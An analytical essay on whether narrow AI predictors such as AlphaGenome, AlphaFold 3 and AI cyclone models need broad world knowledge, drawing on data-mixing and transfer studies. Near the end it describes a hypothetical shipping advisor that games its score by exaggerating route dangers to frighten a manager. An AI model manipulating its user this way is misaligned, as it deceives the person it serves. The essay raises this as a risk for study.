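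*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on laboratory measurements from human and mouse cells, such as how actively a cell copies each gene. AlphaGenome reads a stretch of DNA a million letters long and, for human DNA, predicts 5,930 such measurements along it. To estimate what a mutation does, a researcher runs the model on the normal and mutated sequences and compares the results. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best rival system in 25 of 26 tests of these estimates.

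AlphaGenome outperforms its rivals but isn't accurate in every respect. Avsec and colleagues examined 17,675 cases in which a mutation changes how active a gene is. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50, but fell to 0.10 when they ignored whether activity went up or down. So AlphaGenome gives useful information about the direction of an effect but very little about its size.

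Both of the newer systems gained from breadth within their own fields, without needing data from unrelated ones such as economics. Training on cyclone records as well as general weather let WeatherNext Cyclones predict where storms would go several days ahead, about six hours earlier than it could otherwise have done with the same accuracy. AlphaGenome predicts 11 kinds of measurement and still beats most systems that specialise in one.

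### Altered binding sites

These systems may also work without modeling much of the physics in their own domains. Masters and colleagues tested this for proteins by changing one so that a molecule should no longer fit. The protein was CDK2, which helps control cell division, and the molecule was ATP, which carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in a pocket of CDK2 help hold the negatively charged ATP in place.

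The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP, in three ways, and gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems. They also ran physics-based simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay in the pocket.

| Change to the pocket | Simulated chance that ATP stays | Predictions of the four systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All place ATP in roughly the right position |
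| Smallest amino acid throughout | 42% | All keep ATP in much the same position |
| Bulky amino acids that fill the pocket | 0% | Some move ATP, but two leave it entirely inside |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | All leave ATP in the pocket |

The second row is weaker evidence against the systems than it first appears, because ATP could plausibly have stayed in place. The last two rows are much stronger evidence. Some predicted structures even had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

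Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, a protein that was not in the training data, because the systems might have memorised CDK2, which was. Three of the four again predicted nearly the same position after every change. The researchers then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 pairs of proteins and molecules. Whichever change they made, more than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. Its confidence score was little help in spotting the mistakes.

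One reason may be that the system's input is almost the same for the altered protein as for the original. AlphaFold 3 relies on a search for related proteins, and the search will probably find the same relatives after 11 of about 300 amino acids are changed. Relying on relatives works well in nature, where related proteins usually have similar pockets, but it fails when someone deliberately gives a protein a different pocket from its relatives.

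The systems did respond to some chemistry. In another test, the researchers blocked the places where a sugar forms bonds with its protein, one at a time. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket, though not far enough. Chai-1 moved it out after the first change. Masters and colleagues count this in Chai-1's favour, but in their simulation the sugar was still bound 81% of the time after that change. Neither system seems to have learned the rule that determines when the sugar leaves.

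*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary cases. The systems' accuracy depended strongly on how closely a new case resembled their training data, whichever measure of accuracy the researchers used.

### Storms stronger than any in training

Meteorologists can run a comparable test by leaving the strongest storms out of a system's training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with an AI weather system called FourCastNet. They removed every moment when a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above was active anywhere, which was 25% of the data. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another after removing a random 25% that included no such storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them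 on 20 storms of Category 5, the highest category.

The air pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm gets stronger. In these records, Category 3 storms begin at about 988 hectopascals (the usual unit of air pressure) and Category 5 storms at about 970. The copies trained on strong storms forecast the fall in pressure fairly well. Forecasts from the copies trained without them barely got below 980, so a coastal city relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a moderate storm. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken.

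All the versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem. Strong storms outside the tropics, which have equally low pressure, were still in the training data but didn't help. They get their energy differently than tropical storms do, and they have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

However, when Sun and colleagues removed only the western Pacific's strong cyclones from the training data, the system could still forecast some strong cyclones there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in other oceans. It forecast three of the 13 Pacific storms about as well as the version trained on all the data.

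Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts against a physical law. Away from the ground, the winds around a cyclone should approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, g is the strength of gravity and f depends on the Earth's rotation. Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure. The left side is the inward push from the difference in pressure, and the right side is the push needed to keep the air moving in a circle. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this rule whether or not the system had trained on strong storms. FourCastNet could therefore forecast a Category 5 cyclone fairly well without respecting the balance of forces that holds one together.

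Real events fit this pattern. In April 2024, the area around Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training records. Two AI systems, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted over 50 mm five days ahead, according to *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The systems' training data included many similar storms that brought as much rain or more to other places. The study found no sign that the systems had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, but it did not test this by retraining them from scratch.

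Records broken by a wide margin are harder for AI systems to forecast. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place on land exceeded the local record for that month in the training data, including 162,751 heat records. GraphCast and two other AI systems were mostly more accurate on average than ECMWF's physics-based forecast, but less accurate on these records. The AI systems' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the equations in the physics-based forecast, which still apply in unprecedented weather.

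Alet and colleagues say that WeatherNext Cyclones challenges the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. Three days ahead, its wind speed predictions are on average 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American physics-based model. But their method included training it on a database full of extreme storms. This is a sensible way around the problem, but it doesn't show that the system could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data.

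The newest evidence is more favourable to the AI systems. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested FGN, which uses the same general approach as WeatherNext Cyclones. FGN forecast the locations of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble did. Its peak winds were too weak, but after the researchers corrected for that, strong winds and low pressure occurred together much as they do in the reference data. FGN's training data also included strong cyclones, so it may have learned this relationship from examples without learning the forces behind it.

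### Orbits without gravity

The atmosphere is so complicated that it is hard to say exactly what physics a weather prediction system would need. A planet orbiting a star is much simpler. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a system on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

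They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a star and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If it had, it should need only a few examples to start predicting forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor.

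Next, they trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they instead trained a system that received the true masses, speeds and distances, the same search found the correct law every time.

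The test is somewhat unfair to the original system. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but that planet is also harder to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Keeping track of mass would therefore have done little to help the system predict orbits, even though the force depends on it. But this can't fully explain the result, because three of the five formulas also left out distance, which the system could have calculated from the positions.

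Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained systems on records of the board game Othello and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. As the selective-modelling view would predict, the systems had kept enough information about the board to do the task they were trained on. However, systems that tracked the real board more accurately were better at learning new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

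The failure of one kind of system doesn't rule out learning gravity from orbits. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the original system failed.

The experiments on proteins, storms and orbits strengthen the counterexample because they suggest that a system can predict very well without even a general model of its own domain. But they also show how such a system fails when conditions change, and planners often change conditions on purpose.

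### From a forecast to an evacuation

A defender of the whole-world claim can reply that these systems only answer fixed questions. People choose the question, gather the data, judge the answer and decide how to use it. If so, general knowledge is still necessary, but people supply it instead of the system.

The route from a hurricane forecast to an evacuation shows how much knowledge from outside meteorology each step takes.

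| Step | Who does it | Knowledge from outside meteorology |
|---|---|---|
| Collect observations and records of past storms | Weather agencies in many countries | How to fund satellites and share data across borders |
| Predict 50 or more possible storms | WeatherNext Cyclones | None |
| Combine them with other forecasts | Hurricane forecasters | Very little |
| Issue a warning | Hurricane forecasters | How the public will understand it |
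| Decide whether to evacuate | Local officials | Roads, hospitals, costs and public trust |

WeatherNext Cyclones starts each forecast from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather. ECMWF makes this estimate by combining observations with a physics-based model, so the forecast relies on physics as well as data from the first step. Experts also compiled the cyclone database by hand.

Combining forecasts takes judgement, but much of the process is statistical. Alet and colleagues simulated adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the average of several models that American forecasters use. The new average was about 28% more accurate for a storm's path and 6% more accurate for its wind speed. The gain was partly due to the AI system making different mistakes from the physics-based models, so a forecaster who uses both gets a more accurate forecast than either could provide alone.

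Some decisions at the end of the chain are also simple. Suppose that tying down a port's cranes costs $50,000 and prevents $5 million of damage if a hurricane hits. The port should tie them down if the chance of a hurricane is above 1%, since 1% of $5 million is $50,000. The probability is an interface signal, much like the price of tin, so the port's manager can decide without knowing meteorology and the forecasting system can work without information about cranes.

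The estimated chance of strong winds at the port has to be precise enough for the decision, though. With 50 simulated storms, it can change only in steps of 2 percentage points; with 1,000, the steps shrink to 0.1 points. Alet and colleagues found that when protection costs a thousandth of the possible loss, a forecast made seven days ahead with 1,000 simulated storms is worth more than one made five days ahead with 50.

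Evacuating a city is different from forecasting a storm because the decision changes what happens next. The forecast doesn't affect the storm's path, but the traffic depends on when officials order people to leave and how many obey. A false alarm might also make people ignore the next warning. In the notation of the first section, a weather system estimates p(o′ | h), the probability of what comes next given what has happened so far. A planner needs p(o′ | h, a), which also depends on the planner's action a. When that action is ordering a million people to leave, estimating this probability requires some model of how people behave.

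In genetics, too, people do much of the work before and after the prediction. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* used AlphaGenome to study a disease that inflames the spine. The researchers used statistical methods to choose five promising DNA variants, then ran them through the system. The commentary *AlphaGenome* notes that the system's output estimates how much a variant changes each measurement, not whether the variant matters. Researchers still have to decide whether a small change in one kind of cell could explain a patient's back pain.

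The reply is correct that these systems depend on people with broader knowledge. But the predictor itself contains none of the knowledge in the last two rows of the table, and its forecasts are still among the best in the world. This refutes the strong version as a claim about what a predictor must contain.

### How much narrow prediction can supply

A supporter of narrow AI can accept all this and still argue that prediction is the hard part. Cities had evacuation plans, and officials to carry them out, long before AI, but they needed better forecasts of where a hurricane would go. Alet and colleagues estimate that WeatherNext Cyclones gives forecasters at least an extra day of warning at the same accuracy, about as much as forecasting had gained in the previous decade. This benefit doesn't require a system that can run an evacuation.

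Imperfect predictions can be very useful when people check them. Suppose 100 molecules out of a million would work against a disease, and a prediction system picks all 100 but also wrongly picks 1% of the rest. Only about 1% of the roughly 10,100 molecules it picks would work. But a laboratory that tests 500 of them can expect to find about five that work, while 500 chosen at random from the million would probably include none.

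Drug researchers have had some success with predicted protein structures. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier projects in which searches using AlphaFold 2's predictions found about as many new molecules, of similar quality, as searches using structures measured in a laboratory. The predictions had looked worse than the measured structures in tests on known molecules, so those tests had underestimated their usefulness.

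The same example shows why a planner can't safely treat such a system as a substitute for reality. A planner that made whichever molecule scored highest would again run into the problem of overrated plans, especially if it considered unusual molecules. Predictions for these might not reflect the chemistry, as happened with the altered pockets. But the planner could check its choices with a laboratory or a better model of chemistry, neither of which is a model of people or institutions.

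The share of the benefit that narrow systems can supply also depends on how much of the work is prediction. If a drug takes ten years to develop and finding the right molecule takes two of them, even perfect predictions would save at most two years. The other eight years are spent on things like trials, factories and regulators. To shorten them, an AI would have to deal with doctors, patients and officials. Otherwise, that work would take as long as people need to do it.

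Some predictions also have to account for what people do. A 15-day weather forecast can ignore people, because nothing they do in a fortnight changes the weather in a way anyone could predict, but a 50-year climate forecast depends on how much coal and oil they burn in that time. Climate scientists usually get around this by making a separate forecast for each of several possible levels of emissions. They leave it to others to judge which level is most likely, which requires knowing a good deal about politics and economics.

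The strong version makes a claim about every real-world domain, so the clear exceptions of cyclones and proteins are enough to refute it for prediction. They don't settle its claim about planning, because in every case here, people with general knowledge of the world decided what to predict and what to do with the answer, and nobody tested how well a planner would have done without that knowledge.

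## Whether training on other subjects improves performance in one

The protein and weather systems succeeded without training on unrelated subjects, but this can't show whether such training would have improved them. Developers of language models have a practical reason to find out, because they must decide how much code, law, science and conversation to include in the training text. They can train several models of the same size, with the same amount of computing, on different mixtures and test them all on one subject. Any difference in the results beyond random variation, which they can estimate by repeating each run, comes from the mixture. This is a controlled comparison, which the histories of chess and translation don't provide.

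Transfer is the change in performance on one subject caused by training on another. It can be positive or negative. Researchers usually measure it by loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of about 1.39, and at 50% the loss falls to about 0.69.

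### Adding data and replacing it

Suppose a model trained on 100 million tokens of shipping reports improves when its developers add 100 million tokens of news. The news helped, but another 100 million tokens of shipping reports might have helped more. This doesn't matter to the developers if no more reports exist. The strong version of the whole-world claim, however, requires outside data to help even when data from the domain is plentiful, since developers could otherwise improve a specialist model just by collecting more data from its domain.

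In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) used both designs to study the effect of training on computer code. In one, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the text with code. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of text and added up to 132 billion tokens of code. They also trained text-only models on the larger totals to compare added code with the same amount of added text.

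### What a mixing law measures

A data-mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss on one subject from the share of training that each subject received. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ rⱼ)

for a fixed model size and a fixed amount of training. Lᵢ is the loss on subject i, and rⱼ is subject j's share of the training data. The constant cᵢ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ is a positive number that sets the scale of the rest. The coefficient tᵢⱼ describes how training on subject j affects subject i. Researchers find these numbers by training models on a few dozen mixtures and fitting the formula to the results. Ye and colleagues fitted it to 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages and checked it on eight others. Its predictions of the loss on code were off by about 0.04 on average, compared with 0.88 for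 a guess.

Ye and colleagues interpret a negative tᵢⱼ as a sign that subject j helps with subject i, but this holds only relative to the other subjects. Because the shares add up to 1, adding the same number to all of subject i's coefficients and adjusting kᵢ to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore determine only the differences between coefficients. Moving some training from subject l to subject j lowers the loss on subject i if tᵢⱼ is less than tᵢₗ.

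For example, take a model that has to predict shipping reports, with c = 1.5 and k = 2. Let the coefficients be −2 for shipping reports, −0.8 for news and 0 for recipes. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Training mixture | Σ t r | Loss on shipping reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100% shipping reports | −2.00 | 1.77 |
| 80% shipping reports, 20% news | −1.76 | 1.84 |
| 80% shipping reports, 20% recipes | −1.60 | 1.90 |

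Although the coefficient for news is negative, more shipping reports would be a better use of the last 20% than news, which is itself a better use than recipes.

For a single subject, this formula always gives the lowest loss to a model trained on one subject alone, because the sum in the exponent is just a weighted average of the coefficients. It therefore can't describe a case where a little outside data helps and a lot does harm. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, use a formula that can. In theirs, the mixture contributes

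1 / Σⱼ Cⱼ hⱼ^γⱼ

to the loss, where hⱼ is subject j's share and Cⱼ and γⱼ are fitted numbers. If every γⱼ is between 0 and 1, a small share of any subject with a positive Cⱼ reduces the loss. With γ = 0.5 for both subjects, C = 1 for the domain and C = 0.1 for an outside subject, the best mixture includes about 1% of the outside subject, but this lowers the term by only 0.5%.

So the choice of formula can determine in advance whether a specialist appears to benefit from outside data. Experiments with a pure specialist would show whether it does, but Shukor and colleagues fitted their formula to mixtures in which every subject had at least a 10% share.

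The fitted coefficients still give a rough idea of how training on one kind of text affects performance on another. When Ye and colleagues fitted their formula to five broad kinds of text, performance on each kind depended mainly on training on that kind, and most pairs had little effect on each other. In a few pairs, training on one kind improved performance on the other, as dialogue did for internet text, and in a few it reduced performance, as symbolic data did for prose. If every subject depended heavily on all the others, we would expect many more of the pairs to help. But the coefficients may miss small effects, and *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods of choosing mixtures set such coefficients inaccurately.

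### Code and reasoning

Code is a revealing outside subject because it has a great deal of logical structure but says little about physics, people or institutions. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained one model on 400 billion tokens of text and another on 200 billion tokens of code, followed by 200 billion tokens of text with a little code mixed in. Each had 470 million parameters. The second model had read only about half as much ordinary text, yet it scored 8.8% higher on tests of reasoning in ordinary language. (This is a relative gain, so a score of 50 would become about 54.)

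The effect of code on factual knowledge depended on when in training the model saw it. A model that trained on equal amounts of code and text before switching mostly to text did 4.1% better on factual questions than the text-only model, and 22% better than a model trained on half code throughout. Aryabumi and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with models of 2.8 billion parameters.

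Petty and colleagues tested smaller models, with 374 million parameters, and found a more mixed effect. Training on code improved arithmetic, although when code replaced text, the benefit peaked with code at 40% to 50% of the training data. Code also helped models translate sentences into a formal notation. But as the share of code rose, models did worse on general knowledge and some purely linguistic tasks, even when the amount of text stayed the same. Across the multiple-choice tests, code significantly increased the spread of results and greatly improved performance on some tasks, but it didn't significantly change the average.

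The two teams disagree about facts, perhaps because they introduced code at different stages and in different amounts, but they agree that it can improve performance on some tasks that involve no programming. This is positive transfer, but the skill that transfers seems to be handling structure, so a shipping program might plan better after training on code without having learned anything about canals.

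### Learning from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, further trained the general 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it tried the problems itself, and training made it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that had reached the right answer.

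| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

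Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved all six scores. Imitation produced similar gains in mathematics and planning but made the model worse at programming, medical questions and following instructions. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 other models that were good at mathematics and again found that reinforcement learning transferred better.

The size of the planning gain is hard to interpret. The original model had learned to continue text, not to answer questions, so its very low score may be partly due to giving answers in the wrong form. Training on mathematics could have corrected the form without teaching the model anything about planning.

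The researchers also looked at which words each kind of training had made more likely. Reinforcement learning mainly affected logical connectives such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation affected many words unrelated to the task. This suggests that reinforcement learning taught the model a way of working through problems, which it applied to the science and medicine it had already learned in its original, very broad training. The experiment doesn't show that a model could do well on medical questions after training on mathematics alone, and the medical score rose by only 2.6 points.

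The result gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that a system built for one kind of work may turn out to be good at another. Developers who wanted only to improve a model's mathematics would have improved its programming as well. This is reason to doubt that narrow training on top of a general model keeps its abilities narrow. But it doesn't follow that the model needed to be good at programming to do mathematics, and the model that learned by imitation became much better at mathematics while its programming got worse.

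### Models built for finance and medicine

In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model with about 50 billion parameters. According to *FinGPT* (2023), its dataset contained 708 billion tokens and training cost about $2.67 million. Roughly half of the data was financial and half was general, because its developers wanted general text to support the financial training. Their paper, *BloombergGPT* (2023), reports that it outperformed the other models of similar size they tested. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) adds that it was far ahead at judging whether financial text was positive or negative. However, BLOOM, a general model 3.5 times as large, was better at identifying names.

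Later in 2023, a comparison led by Xianzhi Li found that GPT-4, without special training in finance, was much better than BloombergGPT at answering questions that required calculations from company reports. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying names. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used about a hundred times as much computing to train GPT-4, so its advantage may not have come from broader training, although people often credit that. Nobody knows how a financial model trained with that much computing would have performed, and there may not be enough financial text to train one.

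Medical models offer a closer comparison because many are general models with further training on medical text, so researchers can test each against the model it started from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) did this for seven language models. When each question came with three worked examples, the medical version did better in about 12% of the comparisons and significantly worse in about 38%, with the rest statistical ties.

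Extra medical text therefore helped these models little. But the general models' training data probably already included much of the medical literature, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on other subjects helped them with medicine. Testing this would require two models of the same size, one trained only on medical text and the other on a general mixture with the same amount of medical text.

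Specialising can also work well, as it did for the small translation model that beat GPT-5.2. Whether further training in a domain improves performance seems to depend on how much the general model has already learned about it.

### Removing a subject

Filtering experiments test the reverse, whether leaving a subject out of the training data makes a model worse at others. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The models had much less knowledge of the filtered subject, but the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted later attempts to train them on the subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

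If good performance in every domain required knowledge of everything else, the filter should have worsened performance in other domains. But a defender of the whole-world claim could accept this result, because the filter removed only a small part of one science and left in almost everything about physics, people and institutions. A harder test would remove a broad subject that planners plausibly use, such as politics, and measure how well the model planned shipping routes or hospital budgets.

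Such a test would also have to prevent the model from inferring the missing subject from other text or looking it up when needed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the missing information if someone included it in the prompt or let them search for it.

This last finding supports the selective-modelling view, because it suggests that a planner can do without stored knowledge of a subject as long as it can understand a document about it. That would be a problem for safety, because developers couldn't make a model narrow just by filtering its training data if they then connected it to the Internet. They would also have to restrict what it can read.

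### Whether breadth matters more as performance rises

The graded version predicts that outside knowledge becomes more useful as a planner improves. For training data, we might expect the best share of outside subjects to grow as models get larger and train for longer. Shukor and colleagues tested two formulas that differ on this point. In the simpler one,

L = E + 1 / Σⱼ Cⱼ hⱼ^γⱼ + A/N^α + B/D^β

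where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The mixture affects only the second term, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In the other formula, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale, though not necessarily towards greater breadth.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both formulas to small language models and used them to predict the losses of models with up to seven billion parameters. The more flexible formula was more accurate for scientific papers (average error 1.6% versus 2.1%) but less accurate for code (2.5% versus 1.2%). These predictions don't settle whether the best mixture changes with scale. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out that using the simpler formula amounts to assuming that the ranking of mixtures is much the same at every scale. Ye and colleagues cite studies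 in which the ranking did change.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, give a reason to expect training on other subjects to help less at the highest levels of performance. They assume that subjects share their most common skills, such as grammar and basic logic, but that their rare, specialised skills are separate and compete for space in the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can learn 1,000 skills and that five subjects have 200 skills in common. A specialist can learn 1,000 skills in its subject, while a generalist that divides its remaining space equally learns only 360 in each. In their formula, the loss from unlearned skills is proportional to x^(−b), where x is the number of skills learned in that subject. If b = 0.5, the generalist's loss is 67% higher than the specialist's. If both models can learn ten times as many skills but the subjects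 still share only 200, it is 115% higher, although both losses are much smaller.

This is Goldfeder and colleagues' concern about limited capacity in mathematical form. It assumes that the rare skills are separate, which Dai and Zheng call an idealisation. They found that their formula still fitted artificial data well when up to 40% of the rare skills overlapped. This makes the formula more useful to developers, but a good fit to real data is therefore not evidence that the rare skills are separate.

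Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, reach a result more favourable to breadth by assuming that what is rare in one domain may be common in another. Shipping reports may seldom mention export licences, for example, while legal documents discuss them often. In their mathematical model, the same relationship between inputs and answers holds in both domains, but each feature of the input appears more often in one domain than in the other. The k-th feature is k^δ times as common outside the domain as inside it, so when δ is larger, the outside data contains much more about the features that are rare inside the domain.

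If the domain supplies n examples and the outside source supplies n^γ, the lowest achievable error from the domain data alone shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s/(1 + 2s))

where s measures how quickly the features become less important for the answers. The mixture improves on the rate of either source alone only if δ is above 1 and γ is between 1 − δ/(1 + 2s) and 1. The error then shrinks in proportion to

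n^(−(δ − 1 + γ)/δ)

Suppose that s = 1.5, δ = 2 and γ = 0.75. When n rises from 10,000 to a million, the number of outside examples rises from 1,000 to about 32,000, but their share of the mixture falls from about 9% to about 3%. The error from domain data alone and the error from outside data alone each fall by a factor of about 32, while the error from the mixture falls by a factor of about 56. The mixture's advantage keeps growing as n increases, so a better system gains more from training on other subjects, even though it needs a smaller proportion of outside examples.

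This closely matches what the graded version predicts, but only under the stated conditions. If δ is 1 or less, combining the sources never gives a better rate than the better source alone. With too few outside examples (fewer than about 100 for the first 10,000 in this case), the domain data alone gives the same rate as the combination.

Wu and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model with 81.5 million parameters. The domain was StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the outside data came from six other kinds of text. As the domain data grew from about 4 million to 21 million tokens, they increased the outside data at three rates. At the middle rate, which took the outside data from about 4 million to 31 million tokens, the mixture improved performance on StackExchange faster than either source did alone. They saw no clear advantage of this kind at the slower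 and faster rates. Tokens that were rare on StackExchange made up a larger share of the outside text, as the theory requires.

The experiment supports the theory only loosely. The theory requires the outside data to grow more slowly than the domain data, but at the rate that worked in the experiment, it grew faster. The mixtures also contained more text than the domain data alone, so some of their advantage may have come from extra training. Most importantly, the experiment shows how breadth helps a tiny model with very little training data, while the whole-world claim is about the very best planners. Scores on the other benchmarks in these studies were also mostly well below expert level.

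Wu and colleagues come closest to measuring how much broad training helps as performance in a domain rises. Their results and the experiments on code and mathematics support the weak version of the claim for training data, since some outside data can improve performance in a domain. They don't give the strong version comparable support, because none of these studies found a level of performance that a system could reach only with general knowledge of the world.

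Whether the graded version holds depends on how much the rare parts of different subjects overlap, which may vary by domain. Advanced chess is mostly about positions that matter nowhere else, so it probably resembles Dai and Zheng's model. Shipping seems closer to Wu and colleagues' model, because sanctions and insurance disputes are rare for a ship but routine for lawyers and insurers.

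## Knowing about the world versus acting on it

If shipping resembles Wu and colleagues' model, the best routing program may end up with wide knowledge of law, insurance and politics. It would no longer be narrow, but it might still only route ships. How dangerous a system is depends on what it knows, what it can affect (its reach) and what outcomes it tries to bring about (its aims). People who argue against narrow AI often draw conclusions about a system's reach and aims from what it knows, without explaining how one leads to the other.

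A translator at a peace conference may know as much about politics as the delegates. She also has considerable reach, because the two sides hear each other only through her. She could probably wreck the talks by making a few words harsher, but she doesn't because she is only trying to translate. A lobbyist with the same knowledge in the same position might behave very differently. Knowledge doesn't entail aims, although it does increase the harm somebody could do if their aims changed. Reach is separate from both, since a prisoner may know how to rob a bank and want to, but be unable to get to one.

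In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that humanity should stop short of superintelligence but allow what he calls tool AI. He classifies systems by autonomy, generality and capability. The least problematic are high in only one of these, like AlphaGo, which is very capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems high in two are riskier but more useful, and he would ban those high in all three. On this view, broad knowledge is a reason for caution but not enough to rule a system out.

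### Broad knowledge and bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge of the world. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services with separate jobs, including developing new services, and sees no need for a single agent with goals of its own. He gives translation as an example of a safe service that could become superhuman. *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, which covers an earlier version of his ideas, notes that translation systems can have broad world knowledge and still do only one task.

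Drexler points out that engineers normally set bounds on a system's purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects. The software in a driverless car drives particular cars, usually on particular streets, and a future system for studying cancer would run experiments in particular laboratories. These bounds limit what a system can act on and what it aims to do, but the cancer system could still know about unrelated subjects such as Roman history.

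He applies the same reasoning to advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shipping program advises a manager who makes the final decision. Route X would save $100,000, but it makes the manager nervous, and he would accept it only half the time. Route Y would save $80,000, and he would accept it 90% of the time. If the developers score the program on what the company actually saves, X is worth $50,000 on average and Y is worth $72,000. But the program could score higher by recommending X and exaggerating the dangers of every other route. If this made the manager accept X 95% of the time, X would be worth $95,000 on average.

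Drexler's solution is to score advice by what it would achieve if the client followed it. Route X then scores $100,000 however nervous the manager is, so frightening him does not raise the score. Even if the program contained detailed information about nervous managers, using it would not raise the score either. However, the developers have to estimate what rejected advice would have saved, so they need a good model of shipping. Drexler also warns that competition may favour systems that give seductive advice over those that give valuable advice.

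### How a planner might use what it knows

Yudkowsky thinks such limits are much harder to build than to describe. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky had suggested making advanced AI work like Google Maps, which shows people a plan and leaves them to carry it out. Yudkowsky replied that developers would have to turn "describe the consequences to the user" into a calculation. For example, the system might choose the explanation that would bring the user's beliefs closest to the truth. Choosing words by their predicted effect on a person is already a kind of planning.

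People may also be unable to check the advice. If a system recommends a DNA sequence and says the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. A laboratory could test the protein, but many plans have no comparable test. If people have to trust a system's advice, the system can affect the world almost as much as one that acts directly. Businesses also often let systems act without a human because involving one is slow or expensive. Yudkowsky's examples include factory robots and high-frequency trading programs, which operate without human approval for each action.

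Turning a world model into a planner also takes little extra machinery. If there are ten possible actions at each step, a short program can use the model to predict the results of all 1,000 sequences of three actions and choose the sequence with the best predicted result. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, discusses a similar problem with "microscope AI", a proposal to train a system only to predict, then study what it has learned and let people make the decisions. He thinks a model that can identify somebody's best action probably has to search for good actions internally.

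Even so, a system can search for good actions without wanting anything from the result. Stockfish searches for the best move for whichever side's turn it is. The danger comes from connecting such a search to a lasting aim and giving it a way to act.

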